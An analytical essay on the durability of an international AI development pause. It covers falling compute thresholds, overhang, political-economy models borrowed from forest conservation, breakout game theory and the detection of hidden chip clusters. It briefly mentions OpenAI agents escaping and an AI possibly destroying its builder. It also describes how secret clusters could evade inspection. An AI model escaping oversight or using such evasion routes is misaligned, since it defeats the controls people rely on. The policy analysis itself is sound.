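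How far this applies to AI depends on whether the aim is to stop people using an existing model or to stop them building a better one. It hardly applies to an existing model. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge, which Physics Today quotes, covers whatever people can store and copy in "computer files", and a model's weights are such files. Nobody can explain in words most of what the weights encode, so the same skill in a human expert would be largely tacit, but training has put it into a form that anyone can copy. Unlike a stolen bomb design, which still has to be built, a downloaded model needs only computers to run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year or less, so a given level of performance does not require special computers for long.

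The argument is stronger when applied to building better models. Engineers learn by experience which data to use, how to keep a huge training run stable and which early results to trust, and much of this never appears in papers. If the leading teams broke up for twenty years, their successors would probably have to rediscover some of it. But a pause is unlikely to make these skills fade as completely as a ban on weapons design would, and a short pause would erode very little. Companies would go on training smaller models for ordinary commercial use, which would keep their engineers in practice. A new team could also use existing models to help with its code and to learn unfamiliar techniques.

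Building a frontier model is also a long effort. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a country needs for a nuclear bomb besides the will to build one, including fissile material, processing plants, specialists, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A similar list for frontier AI would include chips, data centres, large amounts of electricity and the people to run it all. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Investors can withdraw, suppliers can refuse to deliver and a government can cut off the power, so a developer must keep its project going, much as the supporters of a pause must keep theirs going. Only the last step is a single event, and inspectors can no longer stop a release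 once the developer has published the weights.

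## Why does a pause become harder to keep as time passes?

Inspectors can enforce a pause only if they can measure what it forbids. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so many proposals limit training compute instead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for some of the leading models of mid-2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt.

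A limit on training compute becomes less effective over time even if nobody repeals it, because developers find better training methods and better data every year. Each improvement lets them reach the same capability with less compute.

### The falling limit

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP when the pause begins would then take about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years, and the parties would have to lower the limit to that level to keep blocking it. If they left the limit at 10^24, developers could legally train models that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the pause began.

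Even a standing rule therefore needs a new decision every year to stay as strict. If the parties can't agree on one, the old number remains in force and the pause gets looser.

A lower limit also forces inspectors to watch smaller groups of chips. The draft agreement lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Sixteen chips would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. After three years of threefold annual progress, the same chips could reach the blocked capability in 27 days. To restore the two-year margin, the parties would have to lower the allowance to 0.6 of an H100, and so monitor every H100 in the world.

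The number of sites this adds depends on how chips are distributed. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the number of clusters larger than size s is proportional to s^(−α). Dividing s by 27 multiplies the number of sites by 27^α, which is about 5 if α is 0.5 and 27 if α is 1.

The extra sites would also be the hardest to find. Satellites can spot a data centre with 10,000 chips but not one with 100, so the authorities would need sales records, informers and sting operations. The draft allows one day to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for those above 16, but it never requires a single H100 to be registered. By the end of the two years, threefold annual progress would let fewer than two chips do what 16 could do at the start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that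 checking the use of even tens of AI chips also requires making sure that nobody is secretly assembling 100 powerful gaming cards.

Small clusters become even more useful if developers can link them. Barnett (2026), also at MIRI, notes in *The Closing Window* that large AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing methods for spreading one training run across many sites. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

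### How certain is the factor of three?

The factor comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

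Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. It takes several scores on a set of tests and measures how quickly the smallest amount of compute used so far to reach each score fell. The median is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold. Results for individual scores range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, so the method is very noisy.

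A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* first attributed its high estimates to two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, but withdrew the point after the author recalculated without them and got 16 and 44. The critic still thought these figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but agreed that three was too low for developers catching up with an existing model.

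Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because developers often don't disclose their training compute and models soon become too capable for the tests.

The table applies a range of these rates to a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit that blocks the same capability after three years | Time 16 H100s would take to reach it |
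|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 91 days |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 27 days |
| 10-fold | 10^21 FLOP | 18 hours |
| 20-fold | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP | 2 hours |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 5 minutes |

The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic, because some improvements mainly help large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes. Developers switched to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but that scale is far beyond what the researchers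 tested.

If large runs produced most of the measured progress, a pause that stops runs from growing would also keep its own limit from weakening as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing, although it adds that researchers might get better at using small runs. Epoch AI, however, notes that capabilities improved over the year before its article without much growth in training compute, and better data seems the more likely explanation. A three-year-old limit would almost certainly be weaker than a new one, but the historical rates are a poor guide to how much weaker.

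Sudden advances are harder to plan for than a steady trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. If parties had agreed to lower the limit by a factor of three every January, another invention like that would leave the limit too high.

### Cheaper chips and more developers

Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, it grows 3.3-fold in three years. If methods also improved threefold each year, the chips needed for a given capability would become about 89 times cheaper over those three years. Equipment that could reach the blocked capability in two years would then cost about $5,600 instead of $500,000. Many hobbyists could afford that, though they would still need electricity, data and skill.

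Manufacturers are also selling more AI computing power each quarter, with the total growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the world's stock grows at that rate while a forbidden training run needs a third as much compute each year as the year before, the run's share of the world's computing power shrinks by a factor of 7.5 every year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a small enough share could fall within the margin of error of the inspectors' instruments.

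Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated, which should help inspectors. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But if the total grew as fast as sales did, the amount owned by everyone else still roughly quadrupled. That increase matters because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, however small their share of the world's total.

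The number of developers who can reach a given level grows for the same reasons. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts 24 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and its median forecast is 165 by the end of 2028. The number of developers will grow more slowly, because one developer can make several models. But developers are already spread across several countries, and Epoch AI's list of such models includes some from Saudi Arabia, France and China.

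Fewer developers can compete at the frontier than behind it. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Money accounts for part of the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But a pause stops progress at the frontier while other developers catch up. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's last model after about two years.

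The longer a pause lasts, the more parties it must bind. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the United States and China might gain a couple of years before someone else did.

### The overhang

During a pause, computing power and ideas that developers are not allowed to use could build up, then cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Critics of a pause call this buildup an overhang. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, quotes Nora Belrose's version of the argument. If the chip performance a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, a dollar will buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. At the faster rate that Epoch AI has measured since 2023,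 it would buy 54 times as much after ten years.

Better methods make the jump at the end of a pause larger. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose chips and methods keep improving on trend during a three-year pause, but nobody may use them for a large run. When the pause ends, developers could use 125 times as much compute with methods 27 times as efficient. Together, these would be equivalent to 3,375 times as much compute with the old methods. Without a pause, developers would have built many intermediate models and could have learned from the faults of each.

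Some evidence suggests that ideas matter this much. *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet does far better on a broad test of knowledge. But developers made many of those improvements by running large experiments and by training on text written by stronger models, and a pause would cut off much of both.

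The extreme case in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how improvements can remain hidden until a pause ends. In this case, capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of the methods, but quality above the level of compute has no effect. Suppose a pause holds compute at 1 while researchers improve their methods from 1 to 10. Capability stays at 1, so the pause appears to be working. If the parties then allow 10 units of compute, capability jumps to 100. It would have risen only to 10 if the methods had stayed the same.

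One reply is that the overhang would be smaller than these trends imply, because companies would have much less reason to buy chips for training runs they could not legally carry out. They would still buy some chips to run existing models. Another reply is that even a complete catch-up would only take AI to about where it would have been without the pause. The jump could still be fast, but governments could raise the limit in small steps and test the new models at each one.

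PauseAI calls the overhang a serious concern but thinks there are strong arguments that it is unlikely. The group would also pause improvements in chips and algorithms, and would not let development resume until developers knew how to build safe AI. It concedes that governments would find algorithms harder to police than chips, because software is harder to trace.

Lifting a pause gradually works only if somebody is still in charge when it ends. If the agreement collapses because a government walks out, every developer can use the accumulated chips and ideas at once. A large overhang of this kind also makes breaking the pause more rewarding and gives others less time to respond. The overhang is therefore a stronger argument against a long pause that might collapse than against one that ends in an orderly way.

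### Elections, attention and dependence

Barnett expects restraint to lose political support as businesses, armies and ordinary people come to depend on AI. Investors have already paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, and AI companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying. Barnett cites one AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. He considers society's dependence hard to reverse but the companies' influence reversible. These claims are mostly predictions, and he acknowledges that job losses and misuse could turn people against AI.

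Dependence on AI might grow more slowly during a pause than before it. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, so they would not lose services they already relied on. They would give up what better models could have done, and would notice this most if a country outside the agreement built one.

Attention may fade because a successful pause prevents the events that would remind people why they wanted it. The evidence in AI is thin. OpenAI released a stronger model after the pause that followed its agents' escape, which fits the idea that alarm wears off, but its chief scientist was still worried at the time. One company's behaviour is also a poor guide to how long voters stay worried.

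Elections are more predictable. A ten-year pause would run through two or three American presidential elections and five House elections. A new president might have campaigned against the pause, and that possibility affects what the current president can credibly promise other countries. The limit also becomes less effective over time, so each new government would have to tighten a restriction it may not have chosen. If the limit had to fall threefold each year, it would be nine times lower after two years and about 59,000 times lower after ten.

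### What could make a pause easier to keep

Restrictions on research would slow the erosion directly. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.3 each year instead of 3, the limit after three years would be 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and 16 H100s would take about 11 months to reach it instead of 27 days. Scher and colleagues think such restrictions could be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and keep track of where they work. Barnett argues that a pause of more than a few months would need some restrictions of this kind. The restrictions would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 could not obviously speed up the development of superintelligence much, but newer models are considerably more capable.

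Chip production is easier to control. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for many forbidden training runs. But AI chips typically last only a few years. If inspectors accounted for every new one, the hidden stock would shrink as the old ones failed.

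A pause on frontier development would also give followers less to copy. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* explains that followers advance quickly partly through distillation and partly because they know their goal is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, for about 3 per cent of the training compute. DistilBERT could be made only because BERT had already been trained, so a pause that kept developers from training a new frontier model would also keep others from distilling it. The highest estimates of how fast compute needs fall therefore apply best to capabilities that some model already has, and a pause would be more durable for capabilities that no model has reached.

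Time can help the inspectors too. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that engineers could develop secure monitoring devices for AI chips in two to five years, and they think fitting them to existing chips could take another one or two. Safety researchers could use the same years to make the next step less dangerous, though PauseAI would still allow some approved training runs for them to study larger models. The inspectors' job would also get harder while the devices were being developed, and how much harder would depend heavily on the limits on research. In two to five years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 9 to 243 at MIRI's rate of threefold a year, but by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.7 if the limits held the yearly rate to 1.3.

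## Why is paying for restraint costlier than paying for development?

Bård Harstad's *The Conservation Multiplier* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2023) compares a lobby that pays governments to clear tropical forest with a donor that pays them to leave it standing. The lobby pays once for each hectare, because cleared forest takes a long time to grow back, but the donor has to pay for the same hectare in every period, because a later government could still clear it.

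### How fear of a successor speeds up clearing

In Harstad's model, a period lasts about one four-year term. The ruling party decides what share of the remaining forest to clear, and the next government inherits the rest. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of a benefit of 1 that arrives one period later. Harstad uses 0.85, which corresponds to a discount rate of 4 per cent a year. Today's ruling party has a probability p of being in office in any given later period. A party gains more from clearing forest while in power than it would if another party cleared the same forest, and Δ is the difference. Ruling parties can spend part of the revenue on themselves, so Δ is probably larger where corruption is common.

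Suppose a party out of office gains 100 when its opponents clear a piece of forest. Harstad's rough figures for Brazil then imply that a party in power gains 133 from clearing it, while leaving it standing forever is worth 132 to either party. A government that trusted all its successors to conserve would therefore gain almost nothing by clearing. But if it expects to lose the next election to a party that will clear the forest, conserving is worth only about 105. It gets 20 from four more years of standing forest and 85 from its opponents' clearing, which is 100 discounted by one period. Leaving aside the cost of clearing, it does better to clear the forest now and gain 133.

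Its successor will reason in the same way about the government after that. Harstad measures the effect by asking how much today's government raises its clearing rate when it expects all later rates to be one percentage point higher. The answer, r, is

r = δ(1 − p)Δ / (c × (1 − δ(1 − x)))

where x is the share of the forest that each government clears and c measures how steeply the cost rises as it clears more. If the ruling party is certain to stay in power, or gains nothing extra by doing the clearing itself, r is zero.

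For Brazil, r is about 0.69. Suppose higher beef prices would raise clearing by 1 percentage point if governments ignored what their successors might do. Because governments expect their successors to clear more too, they raise clearing by another 0.69 points, which leads to a further 0.48, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − r), or about 3.2 points. Harstad calls the additional 2.2 points the conservation multiplier. Kane (2023), in *How to Convince a Country Not to Chop Down Its Rainforest*, explains the multiplier by saying that today's clearing rises by twice the expected rise in future clearing, but in Harstad's paper it rises by only 0.69 times the expected rise.

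Political turnover accounts for most of the clearing in this calibration. Governments clear about 2 per cent of the forest per term, but a party certain to stay in power would clear only 0.5 per cent. If ruling parties gained nothing extra from clearing, they would clear none. The multiplier can also help conservation, since a payment that governments expect to continue makes each of them more confident that the next one will conserve.

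Political turnover speeds up forest clearing even if neither party gains anything extra from being in power, as long as the two want to clear different amounts. In one of Harstad's examples, one party would ideally clear nothing and the other would clear 30 per cent of the forest per term. If each has an even chance of winning every election, the first clears 8 per cent when in office and the second 33 per cent, because each expects the other to mismanage whatever it leaves behind. Payments can then backfire. If a donor pays only the conservation-minded party, that party conserves more, and the other responds by clearing more during its own terms.

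### Why the lobby has more influence

Suppose that clearing a piece of forest is worth a dollar to the lobby and keeping it forever is worth a dollar to the donor, both in present value. The lobby can offer the ruling party up to a dollar to clear it today. Keeping the forest for one more term is worth only 15 cents to the donor, so the donor can offer up to 15 cents now and in every later term, which adds up to a dollar in present value. The ruling party gets the first 15 cents for certain, but it has only probability p of being in office to collect the later payments, which are worth 85 cents. The donor's dollar is therefore worth 15 + 85p cents to the ruling party.

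| Chance p that the ruling party is in office in a later period | Value to it of the donor's dollar | Influence of the lobby's dollar relative to the donor's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 cents | 6.7 |
| 1/7 | 27 cents | 3.7 |
| 1/2 | 57.5 cents | 1.7 |
| 1 | 100 cents | 1 |

The last column gives the ratios Harstad publishes for a country that clears very little of its forest, where the general formula is 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)). He estimates p at about 1/7 for Brazil. The ratios compare what the two sides have at stake. A dollar paid today has the same immediate effect whichever side pays it, but the donor has to pay another next term.

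In earlier models of lobbying, the outcome is efficient if everyone with a stake lobbies. In Harstad's model, this is true only if the ruling party is certain to stay in power. For example, if p is 1/7 and the donor has twice as much at stake as the lobby, doubling both stakes lowers the ideal amount of clearing but raises the actual amount.

The donor also must pay for forest that nobody was about to clear. If a government clears 2 hectares in every 100, the lobby pays for those 2 and the donor for the other 98. On a scale where a party out of office gains 100 from clearing a piece of forest, Harstad's formulas and the Brazilian figures imply that the lobby will start paying once the piece is worth more than about 5 to it. A donor that cannot commit to future payments will offer nothing unless the same piece is worth more than about 230 to the donor.

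### Evidence from the Amazon

Clearing of the Brazilian Amazon has depended heavily on who governs. *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record* (Hannah Ritchie, 2026) groups the yearly figures by president. Clearing fell by three-quarters from its peak during Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's first presidency, in the 2000s. It stayed fairly steady under the next two presidents and rose under Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in 2019. Since Lula's return it has fallen by about three-quarters again, to around 3,300 square kilometres in the year to July 2026, the lowest since records began in 1988. INPE, the Brazilian institute that monitors the forest by satellite, reports in *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica* that clearing fell by 41.8 per cent in the last year alone.

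Norway paid Brazil $1.2 billion for the first of these falls in deforestation, then suspended payments in 2019 after a dispute with Bolsonaro's government over who should control the money. In November 2026, *Norway provides NOK 600 Million to Brazil for historic low deforestation* (Norway's Ministry of Climate and Environment, 2026) announced a new payment for the second fall. Much of the forest Norway is now paying to protect was already standing when it paid the first time.

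Harstad reads the Bolsonaro years as support for his theory. Most analysts had expected Bolsonaro to lose the 2018 election, and his approval ratings were low, so his chances of staying in power probably looked poor. But Brazil's farm lobby had endorsed him, and he may have favoured farming whatever his chances of re-election. The latest figures fit the theory less well. Ritchie wrote just before the October 2026 election that it looked very close, so Lula's government had good reason to fear losing office, yet clearing had just reached a record low. Lula won, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026), but his opponent, Bolsonaro's son Flávio, refused to concede. Clearing might have been lower still if Lula had felt secure, but what each party wants seems to matter at least as much as its chance of staying in power.

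The theory also predicts faster clearing where ruling parties gain more from it and where they are less likely to stay in power. Harstad cites studies that link corruption to the expansion of farmland in tropical countries. He also cites ministers in a transitional government in the Democratic Republic of Congo, who knew they had only about three years in office and gave mining and oil companies generous terms in return for immediate bonuses. *Democratization, Elections, and Public Goods* (Sanford, 2018) used satellite data and more than 500 national elections between 1975 and 2005 to study whether competitive elections increase deforestation, and a later version, which Harstad cites, found that they do. But Sanford's explanation, unlike Harstad's, is that politicians in close races offer voters access to the forest in exchange for support. *Deforestation* (Costa, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025)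 reviews similar findings from Brazil and Indonesia, where clearing rises around some local elections. Elections can therefore hurt forests, but these findings don't establish that fear of a successor is the reason.

The prediction about unequal influence matters most for a pause and has the least support. Harstad writes that future research must test whether lobbies for exploitation have more influence than people who pay for conservation. Costa and colleagues describe his theory in their chapter on politics and lobbying but cite no such test. They do cite research from Colombia in which campaign contributions led to weaker enforcement of environmental rules. That research shows that lobbying works, but it doesn't compare lobbying with a donor's payments. The calibration, which Harstad calls a very first attempt, doesn't test the prediction either, because he chose p so that the model would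 reproduce Brazil's actual rate of clearing.

### The buyer who waits

Donors often pay for conservation late or not at all, even when it is worth far more to them than it costs. Harstad (2016) offers an explanation in *The market for conservation and other hostages*. Someone who buys a car wants to use it, but a buyer of conservation only wants the owner not to destroy the forest, and already has that as long as the owner holds back.

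If the buyer were certain to pay soon, the owner would keep the forest standing and wait for the money, so the buyer could put off paying. If the buyer were never going to pay, the owner would cut the forest down, so the buyer would do better to pay at once. In equilibrium, both therefore act unpredictably. The buyer pays just often enough to leave the owner indifferent between cutting and waiting, and the owner cuts just often enough to leave the buyer indifferent between paying and waiting.

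Suppose that cutting the forest is worth 100 to the owner, keeping it is worth 200 to the buyer, and the price is 150. With a discount factor of 0.85, the formulas in Harstad's 2013 version of the paper give a 35 per cent chance that the buyer pays in each period. If the buyer doesn't pay, there is a 31 per cent chance that the owner cuts the forest. Eventually, the owner sells in 64 per cent of cases and cuts in the other 36 per cent, although a sale would always leave both better off.

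If the buyer can only rent conservation for one period at a time, the owner may cut the forest in any period. At a rent of 22.5 per period, worth 150 if it continues forever, the chance of cutting is about 6.7 per cent in every period. The forest then has an even chance of lasting ten periods and will eventually be cut.

The owner also has an incentive to make the threat of cutting worse, for example by building logging roads, because when cutting is more profitable, the buyer has to pay more often to prevent it. The owner gains nothing by making the forest more valuable to the buyer. Harstad gives an example of late payment in which villagers in the Solomon Islands agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars, received little of the money, and killed as many as 900 dolphins in retaliation.

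More buyers do not solve the problem. In an earlier version of the paper, Harstad found that the owner cuts more forest when several buyers are interested, and each buyer can hope that another will pay. The Tropical Forest Forever Facility, a fund meant to pay countries for keeping their forests, may be having this trouble. Eco-Business' *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility turns one, and is billions short* reports that the fund has a board and is hosted by the World Bank but does not have enough money.

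### Do the models apply to AI?

Neither of Harstad's models is about AI, so applying them to a pause is an inference. The closest match is irreversibility. In slides on the conservation multiplier, Harstad stresses that the effect depends on irreversibility, because a government would have less to fear from its predecessor's decision if it could reverse it. Publishing an AI model's weights is irreversible, but selling access to a closed model mostly is not.

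Changes of government also matter. If two parties had an even chance of winning each election, p would be 1/2 and a dollar of the AI companies' stake would count 1.7 times as much as a dollar of their opponents'. This handicap is much smaller than the one for Brazil. A temporary pause would reduce the cost of restraint further. With a discount factor of 0.85, paying one dollar per term forever costs $6.67 in present value, whereas paying it for two terms costs $1.85.

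In one important way, a forest is easier to protect than a pause in AI development, because governments lose forest a piece at a time. About a fifth of the Brazilian Amazon is already gone, according to Ritchie, and a better government can still save the rest. If one government allows the release of a dangerous model, its successor may have nothing comparable left to protect. The AI lobby may need to win only once to make a whole level of capability available to everyone, although AI development has many steps and a lapse at one level need not end restraint at the next.

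The model also has only one government in power at a time, whereas several countries could develop advanced AI at once. The forest that Brazil saves keeps its value even if Indonesia clears its own, but a donor could pay four countries to hold back on AI and get little for the money if a fifth went ahead. A developer that holds back might also ease the pressure on its competitors or leave them a larger market. Harstad and Mideksa (2017), in *Conservation Contracts and Political Regimes*, study a similar problem with contracts for several forest districts, where the best contract depends on whether conservation in one district makes it easier or harder in the others.

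It isn't clear who would pay for restraint in AI. Norway can pay Brazil because it has money and does not want the land. The countries that could pay the most for restraint in AI are largely the ones developing it, and a government that wants AI for its armed forces may not accept any sum from a rival to give it up. However, a government does not have to pay its own companies to stop them from training a model. It can forbid them to do so, which Norway could not do to Brazil. Within a country, supporters of a pause mostly have to sustain political effort rather than payments.

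Harstad assumes that whoever exploits the resource gains from it, but a government that allows dangerous AI might be harmed along with everyone else. That possibility weakens the case for going first but doesn't remove it. Suppose a ruling party would lose 10 if it built a dangerous system and 20 if its opponents built one after the next election, and that it gains 2 in each term in which nobody builds. If it trusts its successors to hold back, it will hold back too. If it expects its opponents to build next term, waiting is worth 2 minus 17, or −15, so it prefers to build now and lose 10. But if the party would lose 10 no matter who built the system, waiting would be worth −6.5, so it would wait. Fear of a successor therefore speeds up development only if a party thinks it matters a good deal who is in charge when the system arrives.

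Harstad also cites a study in which insecure ownership sped up the clearing of forests but not necessarily the extraction of oil, because oil companies have to invest heavily before they can pump any. Training a frontier model also requires heavy investment up front, so political instability could slow AI development by deterring investors, and a government with a year left in office has little time to finish a new data centre. Ending a ban or permitting the release of a finished model takes less time, so these decisions are the most likely to be affected when a government expects to lose power within months.

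The hostage model suggests that money for restraint will arrive late, because nobody has to pay while developers are still holding back. A country could raise the price of its restraint by building data centres it might never use for a forbidden training run, much as a forest owner gains by building roads. Buyers could only rent restraint, because engineers would keep their knowledge and the country could start again after any single payment. In Harstad's 2013 version, an owner who values the forest for its own sake does worse, because the buyer is less likely to pay. By the same reasoning, a developer that admits it is afraid of its own technology can expect fewer offers of payment to stop.

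## Can rivals keep a pause when one secret advance could end it?

Two governments that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if each expects the other to retaliate against cheating. Suppose two countries each get a payoff of 2.5 a year while both pause AI development, and 1 a year while both race. If one advances alone, it gets 3.2 that year and the other gets 0.6. In a single year, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, because 3.2 is more than 2.5 and 1 is more than 0.6. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer 2.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

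If the countries face the same choice every year, each can pause until the other advances, then race forever. With a discount factor of 0.85 a year, keeping to the pause is worth 2.5/(1 − 0.85), or about 16.7. A country that cheats gets 3.2 once and 1 in every later year, which is worth about 8.9. With these payoffs, the threat of a permanent race is enough to deter cheating for any discount factor above 0.32.

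The folk theorem in game theory shows that rivals could keep a pause, but not that they will. Players who are patient enough can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. Racing every year is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing course on its own.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and also when they were falling behind. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, done after the planned tests of risk levels and risk attitudes found no effect. If governments behave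 similarly, the threat to retaliate is believable, but a single unsafe move can also start a race.

### An advance that nobody can punish

The folk theorem works only if countries can punish a cheat in later years. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a LessWrong essay from February 2026, argues that superintelligence removes that chance. If the first country to build it gains lasting control, nobody can retaliate. In the example, a country that cheated successfully would then get 3.2 every year, worth about 21.3 in total, compared with 16.7 for keeping to the pause. Greater patience doesn't make keeping the pause the better choice, because 3.2 every year is worth more than 2.5 every year at any discount factor.

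*Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (Renault and Ziliotto, 2014) points out that the standard folk theorems for games with changing circumstances exclude games that have several absorbing states with different payoffs. Without that restriction, the outcome can depend on tiny details. In one of the paper's examples, a player can end the game at once, taking a half and leaving the other player nothing. The two can also reach an equilibrium in which each gets a half when the discount factor is about 0.933, but not when it is 0.935. So patience doesn't guarantee that cooperation is possible in such games, but an absorbing state doesn't make it impossible.

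Players can cooperate even if the game is certain to end eventually, as long as they don't know when, so the essay overstates the condition when it says cooperation requires some chance of the game continuing forever. A 5 per cent yearly chance of the game ending for an unrelated reason would lower the discount factor from 0.85 to about 0.81, still far above 0.32. The essay concedes in a footnote that the folk theorem allows for random endings. Its real objection is that a player can deliberately end this game and profit from it.

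The threat to the pause depends on how likely a secret advance is to win outright. Call that probability q, and suppose that otherwise the other country finds out in time and both race from then on. For very patient countries, cheating is worth q × 3.2 + (1 − q) × 1 a year. That is less than the 2.5 from keeping the pause if q is below 1.5/2.2, or about 68 per cent, so the absorbing state breaks this pause only if q is higher. Supporters of a pause can argue that the prize is worth less than it seems, or that inspectors can keep q low.

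The commenter who made both arguments also warned that the AI itself might win and destroy the country that broke the pause. The essay's author replied that this risk makes the prize a gamble, but that nobody can tell whether a rival is using its computers for safety research or to prepare a breakout. The author also worried that the countries most willing to defect would be the most reckless, a selection effect much like the unilateralist's curse.

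The essay recommends that a country pause or defect depending on which choice has the smaller worst-case regret, the gap between what the country gets and what it could have had with hindsight. If it pauses and a rival wins, it becomes permanently subordinate. If it defects and others catch it, it suffers sanctions or military strikes, which the author treats as a limited loss. The author concedes in a footnote that this comparison might fail if the punishment were nuclear war. The same exception should apply to extinction caused by a country's own AI, which is at least as bad as nuclear war.

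An earlier essay by the same author, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, criticised a proposal to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It argued that sabotage only delays a project and so cannot outweigh a possibly infinite prize. The author has since called using infinite payoffs a mistake. If the prize is finite, the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught both matter.

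### Can inspectors see a breakout coming?

The commenter also argued that inspectors can watch chip factories and giant data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: checking what known chips are doing, following new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are feasible, if only because governments could cut the power to known chips or halt production. Finding hidden chips becomes much harder as clusters get smaller.

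A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and an entire 100-chip facility fits in a 12-metre container.

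These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide what they build. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers have traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Inspectors could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a government might be able to generate the electricity secretly. Spies and whistleblowers could still expose such a project.

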